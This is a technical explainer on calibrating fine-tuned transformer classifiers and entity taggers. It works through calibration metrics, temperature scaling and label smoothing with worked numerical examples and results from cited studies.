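# Temperature scaling, label smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout in fine-tuned transformers: when they calibrate and when they fail

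## Confidence, calibration error and entity recognition

A classifier is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, assigning probabilities higher than their accuracy. Temperature scaling, label smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout are three standard remedies. They are easy to add to a transformer, but they have a better record in classifying whole texts than in named entity recognition, the task of finding names in running text.

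### From text to probabilities

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layer by layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". Developers first pretrain the network on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set for one task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words, largely by hiding 15% of the tokens and training the network to predict them. To get a classifier for a new task, they added one output layer and trained all the weights on the labelled examples.

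Suppose the task is to mark a review as positive, neutral or negative. BERT puts a special token in front of the text, and after the last layer the vector for that token, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of the model, stands for the text as a whole. The output layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights with one row per class, which yields one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

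pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model's answer is "positive", and its confidence is the probability of that answer, 0.844.

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. A gap of 2 makes one class exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Scaling up the logits widens the gaps and so raises the confidence. If all three double, to 8, 4 and 2, the answer is still "positive" but the confidence rises to 0.980.

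Fine-tuning encourages this kind of growth because it minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label. If "positive" is the true label, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. If "neutral" is the true label, the loss rises from 2.17 to 4.02, but late in training a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, so few such increases remain to limit the logits. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed the effect in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on unseen photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them rose, so its probabilities got worse even as it chose the right class more often. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in networks with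 less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have established a cause.

Dropout is an older precaution against overfitting, the tendency of a network to do much better on its training data than on other data. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, switched off each hidden unit (a single number that the network computes between input and output) at random, with probability 0.5, each time the network processed a training example. A unit then can't depend on particular other units and has to be useful alongside many different combinations of them. At test time they switched every unit back on and halved the outgoing weights to compensate for having twice as many units active. The full network approximates the average of a huge number of thinned-out networks with far less computation.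 With a single hidden layer and a softmax output, its prediction exactly matches the geometric mean of theirs. BERT uses a lower dropout rate of 0.1 in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In ordinary use dropout is off, so the same text always gets the same probabilities.

### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as a condition on the predicted class Ŷ, the true class Y and the confidence P̂:

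P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. A model is overconfident where its accuracy is below its confidence, and underconfident where it is above. Calibration cannot be checked directly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and two predictions rarely share exactly the same value. The usual solution is to sort predictions into bins of equal width, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy.

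A reliability diagram plots that comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The bars of a perfectly calibrated model reach the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model fall below it. In the diagrams that Guo and colleagues drew for one image dataset, an old five-layer network stays close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer network is more accurate but falls well below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only a few cases.

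Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For n predictions in bins Bₘ,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the accuracy in a bin and conf its mean confidence. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In an example with 100 predictions in two bins, the first bin holds 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95. Of these, 54 are right, so accuracy is 0.90 and the gap is 5 points. The second bin holds 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.75. Of these, 24 are right, so accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 15 points. ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 points, and MCE is 15 points.

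In this example the model is overconfident in both bins, so ECE equals the difference between overall mean confidence (87%) and overall accuracy (78%). If 36 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would have been underconfident in that bin by the same 15 points. ECE would still be 9 points, but mean confidence and accuracy would differ by only 3. The absolute value in the formula stops opposite errors in different bins from cancelling, but errors within a single bin can still cancel.

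For scale, the five-layer network in Guo and colleagues' comparison had an ECE of 4.9 points and the 110-layer one 16.5. Most of the image and text classifiers they trained fell between 4 and 10. These figures depend somewhat on the binning, so a difference of a point or so between papers means little. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, Jagannatha and Yu (2020) used 20 in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, and Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) used 10 in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*.

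MCE is much less stable than ECE. When Hashimoto and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer five times to find names in broadcast news, ECE averaged 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, while MCE averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 24. MCE is probably less stable because a single bin with very few predictions can determine the maximum.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier can be badly calibrated and still give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. For example, it might answer ten questions, getting eight right at a confidence of 0.99 and two wrong at 0.95. Its mean confidence is 0.982 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE with ten bins is 18.2 points, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A classifier that also got eight right but gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.80 would have an ECE of zero, and its confidence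 wouldn't help find the two mistakes.

Whether a model needs good ranking or good calibration depends on how its confidence scores are used. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise gives no answer or passes the case to a person. This requires a good ranking. A hospital that wants human coders to check the least certain tenth of its records doesn't need calibrated scores, and neither does anyone who sets the threshold by measuring error rates on labelled data. Calibration becomes necessary when someone uses the score as a probability, whether to calculate the expected loss from a mistake, combine it with another model's output, or tell a reader that a claim is 95% certain.

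Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* and offer a measure for ranking alone. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. One of their image classifiers had an error rate of 29% when it answered every image and about 6% when it answered only the more confident half. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better.

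AURC also rises when a model simply makes more mistakes. To remove that effect, Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of the best possible ordering for the same classifier, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. The remainder is the excess AURC, or E-AURC. With eight right answers out of ten, the best ordering has zero risk for the first eight answers, then 1/9, then 2/10, which averages 0.031. The overconfident classifier above achieves this order, so its E-AURC is 0. If one of its two wrong answers had instead received the highest confidence, the risk would start at 1 and fall slowly (1/2, 1/3 and so on), averaging 0.303, and E-AURC would rise to 0.27.

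For a classifier with error rate r, the best possible AURC is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For the 10,000 images in Geifman and colleagues' example, the approximation gives 0.04800, and the exact value is 0.04802. For ten predictions, the approximation is too inaccurate to use, giving 0.021 when the exact value is 0.031. Hashimoto and colleagues multiply E-AURC by 1,000 in their nearest-neighbour study, so the 0.27 above would appear there as 272.

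### Names as token labels

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each a type. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* describes a competition whose data researchers still use. The data has four types: persons, organisations, locations, and a miscellaneous class that includes words like *Italian* and events like the *1000 Lakes Rally*. OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of text in six genres from newswire to telephone conversations, has 18 types.

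A name can span several words, but a classifier labels one word at a time. Ramshaw and Marcus, in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, marked phrases by tagging each word, and this became the standard solution. In the version that Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra list as IOB2 in *Representing Text Chunks*, the first word of a name gets a B label (begin), its later words get an I label (inside), and every other word gets O (outside). The B and I labels also carry the type, as in B-PER for the first word of a person's name, so eighteen types need 18 B labels, 18 I labels and one O, or 37 in total. The original scheme used B only where one phrase directly follows another, and the CoNLL-2003 files do the same, so B labels are rare there but common in IOB2 data.

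Here is a short sentence with its IOB2 labels. The confidences are made-up numbers for illustration.

| Token | Label | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marie | B-PER | 0.99 |
| Curie | I-PER | 0.98 |
| joined | O | 0.99 |
| the | O | 0.99 |
| University | B-ORG | 0.96 |
| of | I-ORG | 0.95 |
| Paris | I-ORG | 0.90 |

"Paris" alone would be a location, but here it is part of a longer name. When one name contained another, the CoNLL annotators usually marked only the outer one.

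For a transformer, entity recognition is classification repeated at every token. The output layer takes each token's vector, instead of only the vector of the special token at the front, and produces 37 logits, which a softmax turns into 37 probabilities. When the tokeniser split a word into pieces, Devlin and colleagues used the first piece to predict its label. They did not add a conditional random field (CRF), a final layer that scores neighbouring labels jointly, so nothing in their model rules out an I-ORG label directly after an O.

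Users of such a system usually want a probability for a whole name, such as "University of Paris", rather than for each token. The standard rule multiplies the probabilities of the name's tokens, which here gives 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.82, and for "Marie Curie" 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.97. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe compute entity confidence this way in *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?* (2024) and in their nearest-neighbour study. This rule tends to give long names lower confidence than short ones. For example, five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77.

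The rule is justified because the tagger, given the text, computes each token's probabilities separately, so the probability it assigns to three particular labels together is the product of their individual probabilities. Jagannatha and Yu frame the same idea more generally. They calibrate the probability of an event, defined as the set of all label sequences for the sentence that contain the predicted name, which occurs if the correct sequence is in that set. They reject the probability of the complete label sequence as a measure of confidence because there are so many possible sequences that any one of them gets a small share of the probability. Seven tokens with 37 labels allow about 95 billion sequences. In the example the full sequence has a probability of 0.78, but a long sentence would score far lower even if every name in it were easy to recognize.

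The product slightly overestimates the probability that a name is exactly right, because it leaves out the word after the name. That word must not be labelled I-ORG, or the name would extend past "Paris".

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count a predicted named entity as correct only if its span and type both match the annotation exactly. If a model labels "University of" as an organisation and "Paris" as O, it gets two of the three token labels right but the entity wrong. Each predicted entity therefore has one confidence score and is either correct or incorrect, so ECE, MCE and E-AURC apply as before.

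In their data augmentation study, Hashimoto and colleagues measure calibration on the entities in the model's single most probable labelling. This takes little computation, but it leaves out names the model misses altogether, because they have no predicted entity and so no confidence. Scoring every possible span would include those names, but Hashimoto and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation on the long sentences of OntoNotes. One can also compute ECE over single tokens, which Jagannatha and Yu point out is ordinary multi-class calibration, but the O label then dominates the average.

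Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, which the user fits on held-out data after training. Label smoothing moves a small share of the probability in the training targets from the true class to the others. With Monte Carlo dropout, the model processes each text several times at inference with dropout switched on, and the user averages the probabilities.

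## Fitting a temperature on held-out data

Temperature scaling changes a trained network's confidence without changing its weights or its answers. With a positive temperature T, the softmax becomes:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence, while a T below 1 widens the gaps and raises it. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 of the review example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "positive" falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K as T grows, and the probability of the top class approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

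Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling as a calibration method for deep networks in 2017 and knew of no earlier use for that purpose. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point to what seems to be an earlier use. In 1958 the statistician David Cox fitted the same parameter to yes-or-no forecasts to test whether their probabilities were right.

The procedure has four steps.

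1. Hold out labelled examples that the network does not train on, from the same source as the texts it will classify.
2. After fine-tuning, run the network over them once with dropout off, and save the logits and the true labels.
3. Find the T that minimises the mean NLL on the saved logits.
4. At test time, divide each new set of logits by that T before the softmax.

The network doesn't run again during step 3, so the search takes a fraction of a second. If a system returns only probabilities, their logarithms can replace the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that the result is identical, because the two differ by a constant that the softmax cancels. The logarithm of a stored probability of exactly zero is minus infinity, which *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) replaces with about −90.

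Accuracy cannot change, because dividing by a positive number leaves the logits in the same order and the largest stays the largest.

### The condition at the optimum

The mathematics is simpler in terms of β = 1/T. The loss on one example with true class y is

−ln q_y = −β z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(β zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to β is Σₖ qₖzₖ, the average logit weighted by the model's own probabilities. The mean loss over n held-out examples therefore reaches its minimum where

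(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ,yᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ zᵢₖ

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is the average that the model's probabilities imply. Mattei and Loureiro restate this in terms of the loss, saying that at the best T, the NLL on the held-out labels equals the NLL expected if the model's probabilities were correct. An overconfident model has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, and raising T closes the gap. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities, which is never negative, so the loss is convex in β and every local minimum is global.

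Suppose a model makes 100 two-class predictions, each with a margin of 4 between the two logits, and gets 90 right. Its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982, which is 8.2 points above its accuracy. If the logits are 4 and 0, the average logit of the true class is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The average logit expected under the model's probabilities is 4q, where q is the confidence after scaling. The NLL is lowest when these two averages are equal, at q = 0.90. That confidence requires a margin of ln 9 = 2.197, so T = 4 / 2.197 = 1.82. Scaling by this temperature lowers the mean NLL from 0.418 to 0.325.

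If the classifier is then used in a new domain where the margin is still 4 but only 70 of 100 answers are right, the old T still gives a confidence of 0.90, which is 20 points too high. The scaled margin should be ln(7/3) = 0.847, so T should be 4.72. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, which is not true here. The error can't be detected from the logits, since the margins are the same in both domains, or from the old held-out set, which still looks perfectly calibrated. Detecting it requires labeled data from the new domain. Even 100 labels would help, because they estimate an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 4.6 points.

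### When T reorders predictions

Selective prediction depends on how inputs rank by confidence. With two classes, T cannot change this ranking because the confidence for a margin m is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), which increases with m at any T. E-AURC therefore stays the same.

With three or more classes the order can change. Consider one input with logits (6, 0, −40) and another with (7, 0, 0).

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
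| --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 0, −40) | 0.9975 | 0.953 |
| (7, 0, 0) | 0.9982 | 0.943 |

The second input has a wider gap to its nearest rival but has two rivals at that distance, while the first has only one that matters. The gap counts for more at low T and the number of rivals at high T, so the second input has the higher confidence until T reaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, and the first has the higher confidence above that. In general, temperature scaling preserves only the ranking of classes within a single prediction, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as preserving the ranking of predictions. Anyone who uses confidence to decide which cases to send to a person should compute E-AURC before and after scaling, since scaling can raise or lower it.

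### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of dataset and network, 15 for images and four for text. They compared it with several other corrections, including two more flexible ones, vector scaling and matrix scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and added constant. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K weight matrix and b is a vector of K constants, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. Guo and colleagues fitted both by minimising NLL on the same held-out data they used to fit T. The table gives ECE in points for six of the combinations.

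| Data | Classes | Held-out examples | Unscaled | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 110 layers | 100 | 5,000 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet photographs, 152 layers | 1,000 | 25,000 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | did not converge |
| 20 News articles | 20 | 2,259 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Reuters articles | 8 | 1,097 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
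| Film reviews, two classes | 2 | 872 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 5 | 1,101 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was Reuters, where ECE was already low and rose from 0.85 to 0.91. Temperature scaling usually beat the other methods on images and did about as well as they did on text, though it only halved ECE on 20 News. The text networks were much simpler than transformers. One averaged word vectors, and the other was a recurrent network that followed each sentence's parse tree.

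Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it amounted to temperature scaling with extra parameters. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

### Choosing the held-out set

Guo and colleagues allow T to be fitted on the same held-out set used to tune hyperparameters, and with only one parameter to fit, overfitting is unlikely. Sampling error is a bigger concern. In the worked example, the fitted confidence equals the held-out accuracy, so any error in the accuracy carries over to the confidence. With 100 examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, and accuracies within one standard error give a T between 1.55 and 2.10. With 1,000 examples, the range narrows to 1.73–1.91.

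Fitting T on the training examples can make an overconfident model even more confident. If the network gets 99.9% of them right at a margin of 4, the best T for that data is 0.58, and a T below 1 raises confidence. A fitted T below 1 is a sign of this mistake if the network's confidence on new text is higher than its accuracy.

A similar problem arises when the model makes no mistakes on the held-out set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, so there is no best value and the search runs to the bottom of its range. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding T below 1 or regularising the fit slightly. A T at the top of the range suggests that the model does no better than chance on the held-out data. Swapped label names can cause this and are worth ruling out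 first.

Held-out data can also be used to choose which training epoch to keep. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) observe that validation loss reflects both how well the model separates the classes and how well its confidence is scaled. A later epoch can separate the classes better but have a higher loss because it is overconfident, which fitting T would fix. They therefore fit T after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest loss after scaling. On image benchmarks, this gave a lower test loss than stopping on the unscaled loss and scaling afterwards. On tables of mixed data, it helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, and the results were noisier on small ones. They did not test text, but they expect the same conflict in fine-tuning, which also usually takes several epochs.

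### Choosing the solver and the search range

In their early-stopping study, Berta and colleagues found that most existing code runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, on T instead of β = 1/T. The loss is convex in β but not in T. It still has a single minimum in T, but the choice of step size sometimes left the fit short of it. They instead use bisection to find where the derivative with respect to β is zero. Because this derivative increases with β, one can check its sign at the midpoint of the range, keep the half that contains the zero, and repeat. Bisection was faster than four other implementations and gave an equal or lower test loss.

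The Hitchhiker's Guide still uses L-BFGS, starting from T = 1.5. The Python library scikit-learn uses Brent's method, a standard one-dimensional search. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses a ternary search between 0.01 and 100 that stops when the interval is narrower than 0.0001, which takes about 35 steps. The paper's justification is that the loss is convex in log T. The loss is not convex at high T, where it flattens out towards ln K, but a ternary search needs only a single minimum.

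The code that accompanied the 2017 work had a convergence fault too. For their matrix-scaling paper, Berta and colleagues compared calibration methods on 1,365 combinations of model, tabular dataset and data split. The 2017 code raised the test loss by 0.028 on average, while their own temperature fit lowered it by 0.015. The maintainers have since fixed the fault, but results from older copies may be unreliable.

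An unfinished fit is easy to detect. The search range includes T = 1, which leaves the loss unchanged, and very large T, which brings it close to ln K. If the search worked, the held-out loss after scaling can't be higher than either the original loss or ln K. The observed and expected NLL should also agree.

### Choosing what to minimise

NLL is the usual choice, but one mistake with a wide margin g adds about g/T to the loss, so a few mislabelled examples can push T up until the mean confidence on the held-out data falls below the accuracy. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, avoid this by choosing the T at which the two are equal. On eight combinations of image dataset and network, the two criteria gave similar temperatures, such as 1.78 and 1.86 for one network and 2.14 and 2.28 for another. Matching confidence to accuracy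 never gave a higher ECE than NLL, but it lowered the ECE by at most half a point. They also constructed synthetic problems where matching does clearly better. In practice the choice seems to matter little, and computing both temperatures is a quick check.

If only certain decisions matter, T can be fitted for those. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) chooses T to improve calibration near the decision boundaries, where a small change in probability would change the decision. Probabilities elsewhere may get worse, which would also worsen the estimate of the overall expected cost. The study is preliminary, and the method still needs testing on more datasets.

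### One temperature or one per class

Vector scaling has 2K parameters and matrix scaling has K(K + 1). That makes 74 and 1,406 for the 37 labels of OntoNotes, and 200 and 10,100 for 100 classes. Overfitting explains the 25.5 points in the table above. When these methods overfit, the loss falls on the data used for fitting and rises on other data, so anyone who tries them needs a second held-out portion to detect it.

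Both can also change the model's answers. If vector scaling multiplies the logits 4 and 3.5 by 0.5 and 0.7, they become 2.0 and 2.45, and the prediction switches to the second class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, of all corrections of the form Wz + b, only temperature scaling keeps the top class the same for every possible set of logits. A more flexible correction that never changes an answer therefore has to be nonlinear, such as a small network that picks a different T for each input.

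Guo and colleagues thought that regularisation would not make a correction with tens of thousands of parameters work. Berta and colleagues have since made matrix scaling work by fitting a temperature first and then penalising departures from it, with penalties that weaken as the held-out set grows. The average changes in test loss across their 1,365 tabular experiments were as follows.

| Method | Change in test loss |
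| --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | −0.015 |
| Vector scaling, regularised | −0.017 |
| Matrix scaling, regularised | −0.021 |
| Matrix scaling, unregularised | +0.064 |

Regularised matrix scaling improves only slightly on a single temperature for large networks. On the logits of a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the loss by 0.602 and regularised matrix scaling by 0.608. For an old five-layer network on the same dataset, the reductions were 0.134 and 0.273, so the extra parameters were worth having. None of these experiments used text.

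### What a single temperature cannot correct

Berta and colleagues describe a two-class case in which a single temperature calibrates the model exactly. The gap s between the two logits follows a normal distribution with mean m for one class and −m for the other, and variance v for both. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds at any s are 2ms/v, so T = v/(2m) calibrates every prediction. For m = 4 and v = 16, T = 2.

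If one class is nine times as common as the other, the true log-odds gain a constant, ln 9 = 2.20, at every s. Dividing by T cannot add a constant, so the correction also needs an intercept. If the variances differ, the log-odds contain a term in s², which vector and matrix scaling can't add either. After scaling, this kind of misfit leaves some bars in the reliability diagram above the diagonal and others below it.

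One of the networks that Clarté and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 probably had this problem. Setting T so that mean confidence matched accuracy on the validation images only reduced its ECE from 5.3 points to 4.4 on the test images. Unless the two sets of images differed a lot, most of the remaining error must come from overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others.

When a dataset mixes easy and hard cases, calibration errors may not show up even in the diagram. Suppose half the predictions are 98% accurate and the other half 82%, all with a margin of 4. Overall accuracy is 90%, so T is 1.82 and every prediction gets a confidence of 0.90. ECE is then zero, although the first half is underconfident by 8 points and the second is overconfident by 8. These errors appear only when ECE is computed separately for each group. Token labelling has this kind of mixture, since most tokens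 carry the easy O label.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove a stronger negative result in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They consider networks that fit every training label with high confidence, on data where some inputs could belong to either of two classes. Even a T chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities leaves an error that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes.

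A simplified case with 100 classes shows why. In a region where two classes are equally likely, the network puts nearly all its probability on one of them and treats the other like the 98 wrong classes. Raising T moves probability from the top class evenly to the other 99. The best T gives the top class 0.5 and the other likely class only 0.005. The confidence is then correct, and ECE would be zero, but the NLL is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge measure error over the whole distribution, so their theorem matters most to someone who uses the probabilities of the runner-up classes.

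Their experiments are weaker evidence than the proof because they followed the 2017 implementation, so the temperature fit had probably not converged. They report an NLL of 4.30 after temperature scaling on two heavily overlapping classes, but a very large T would bring it down to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

When classes overlap in language tasks, people often disagree about the right label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compares model predictions with the full distribution of human labels instead of one correct label per example. A temperature fitted to single labels left a gap between predictions and that distribution in all nine configurations, and the gap was about thirty times larger in language than in vision. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve instead of a single temperature, left the same kind of gap. The language models had 66 to 340 million parameters and were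 trained for one epoch on 10,000 examples, so the size of the gap may change with more fine-tuning.

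## Training with smoothed labels

Label smoothing changes the targets the network trains on. The developer therefore has to choose it before fine-tuning, and it can change the model's answers as well as its confidence. The symbol ε (epsilon) stands for the share of probability that smoothing spreads out. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the target for a positive review changes from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 to make an image classifier more accurate. Its effect on calibration became a subject of study later, notably when Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) asked *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*

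### Two conventions

Two formulas are in use, and they give the same ε different meanings.

| Convention | Target for the true class | Target for each wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε spread over all K classes | 1 − ε + ε/K | ε/K |
| ε spread over the K − 1 wrong classes | 1 − ε | ε/(K − 1) |

Müller and colleagues spread ε over all K classes, as does *probly* (2026), a toolkit for estimating uncertainty. *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) spreads it over only the incorrect classes. Spreading ε over all classes lowers the true class's target by ε(K − 1)/K rather than the full ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.05 with two classes, 0.067 with three and 0.097 with 37, so the conventions differ by a factor of two for yes-or-no tasks and hardly at all for entity labels. The formulas below spread ε over all K classes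 unless noted.

### The ceiling on confidence

For a target t, the training loss on one example is −Σₖ tₖ ln pₖ, and its derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − tₖ. With an ordinary target, the derivative for the true class is p − 1, which is always negative, so training never stops raising that logit. With a smoothed target, the derivative reaches zero when the model's probabilities equal the target. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two target values gives the gap between the true class's logit and every other logit at that point:

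z_y − zₖ = ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε)

For ε = 0.1 the values are as follows.

| Classes | Top probability | Logit gap | Logit gap if only wrong classes share ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.950 | 2.94 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 3.33 | 2.89 |
| 37 | 0.903 | 5.81 | 5.78 |

In the review example, doubling the logits lowers the ordinary loss but raises the smoothed loss from 0.336 to 0.354, because the new confidence of 0.980 is above the target of 0.933. Smoothing thus removes the incentive for logits to grow late in fine-tuning.

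Label smoothing also introduces its own error. Xia, Laurent and colleagues point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) that a smoothed model learns a softened version of the true probabilities. If the true probability of a class is π, the output that minimizes the training loss is (1 − ε)π + ε/K. With three classes and ε = 0.1, an answer that is right 99% of the time should get a confidence of 0.924, almost 7 points too low. Smoothing therefore makes calibration worse if the model would otherwise learn the true probabilities, and helps only if it would otherwise be overconfident.

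Suppose a three-class model's confidence on almost every new text is near 1 without smoothing and near 0.933 with it. If the model is 85% accurate, smoothing cuts its overconfidence from 15 points to about 8. If it is 99% accurate, smoothing replaces 1 point of overconfidence with almost 6 points of underconfidence.

In practice, confidence on unseen data varies more than this. Müller and colleagues compared smoothing with temperature scaling on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation, where the model chooses one token at a time. The table gives ECE in points.

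| Task | Unsmoothed | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 15.0 | 2.1 (T = 1.9) | 2.4 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet photographs | 7.1 | 2.2 (T = 1.4) | 3.5 (ε = 0.1) |
| Translation, next token | 5.6 | 1.8 (T = 1.13) | 1.9 (ε = 0.1) |

The CIFAR-100 network was well calibrated even though it classified only about 73% of new images correctly, far below its confidence ceiling of 0.95. Its vectors for training images were packed tightly around a point for each class. It was calibrated on new images because their vectors spread back towards the middle, which produced the full range of confidences.

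Label smoothing can improve a model's ECE but worsen its NLL. It improved the translation model's translations and ECE, but an unsmoothed model had a better NLL at every temperature that Müller and colleagues tried.

### Several tokens in one name

When a user multiplies token probabilities to get the confidence in a name, the ceiling applies once per token. With 37 labels and ε = 0.1, if every token has its target probability, a one-token name gets a confidence of 0.90, a three-token name 0.903³ = 0.74, and a five-token name 0.60. A tagger that gets 90% of three-token names right would then be underconfident by 16 points on them. A single temperature cannot correct names of every length unless accuracy falls with length at the same rate as the product.

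Huang, Luo and colleagues measured this effect on four systems that read words in photographs and two that transcribe Mandarin speech. As with entities, an output was correct only if every part was, and its confidence was the product of the parts' confidences. Smoothing raised ECE from 3.1–3.7 points to 18–19 on the word readers, and from about 15 and 16 points to 42 on the speech systems. The speech systems were overconfident before smoothing, but afterwards no sentence reached a confidence of 0.6.

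Their remedy is to make ε depend on the length L of the sequence:

ε = 1 − (1 − ε′)^(1/L)

Here ε′ is the smoothing for the whole sequence. With ε′ = 0.05 and three tokens, each token gets an ε of 0.017, and the three targets of 0.983 multiply to 0.95. The rule is easy to apply because the length is known from the training data. An entity tagger could use the length of each annotated name, but someone would still have to decide how much to smooth the O tokens between names.

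### Choosing epsilon

The usual default for ε is 0.1, and the benchmark in *probly* fixes it at that value. Trying a new ε, unlike trying a new temperature, requires another fine-tuning run, so developers rarely test more than three or four values. The result depends a good deal on the criterion they use to choose among them.

Choosing ε by accuracy can lead to far too much smoothing for good calibration. When Müller and colleagues trained a 56-layer network to sort photographs into ten classes, its accuracy kept improving up to ε = 0.6. That setting caps the target confidence at 0.46, far below the 87% accuracy that even a much weaker network reached on such photographs.

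F1, the usual score for entity recognition, can mislead in the same way. It combines precision (the share of predicted names that are right) with recall (the share of true names found). Zhu and Li (2022), in *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition*, smoothed the labels at the edges of names and tuned ε by F1 on development data. Their best F1 on CoNLL-2003, 93.65, came at ε = 0.3, where the model was underconfident. Calibration was best at 0.1 or 0.2, where F1 was at most 0.15 points lower.

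Selecting by ECE avoids that problem but ignores how well confidence ranks the answers. A reasonable compromise is to choose ε by accuracy or F1, check that E-AURC has not risen, and then fit a temperature to correct the overall level of confidence. Comparisons of ε by loss should use the ordinary NLL, because the smoothed loss cannot fall below the entropy of its targets, which changes with ε and is 0.29 for three classes at ε = 0.1.

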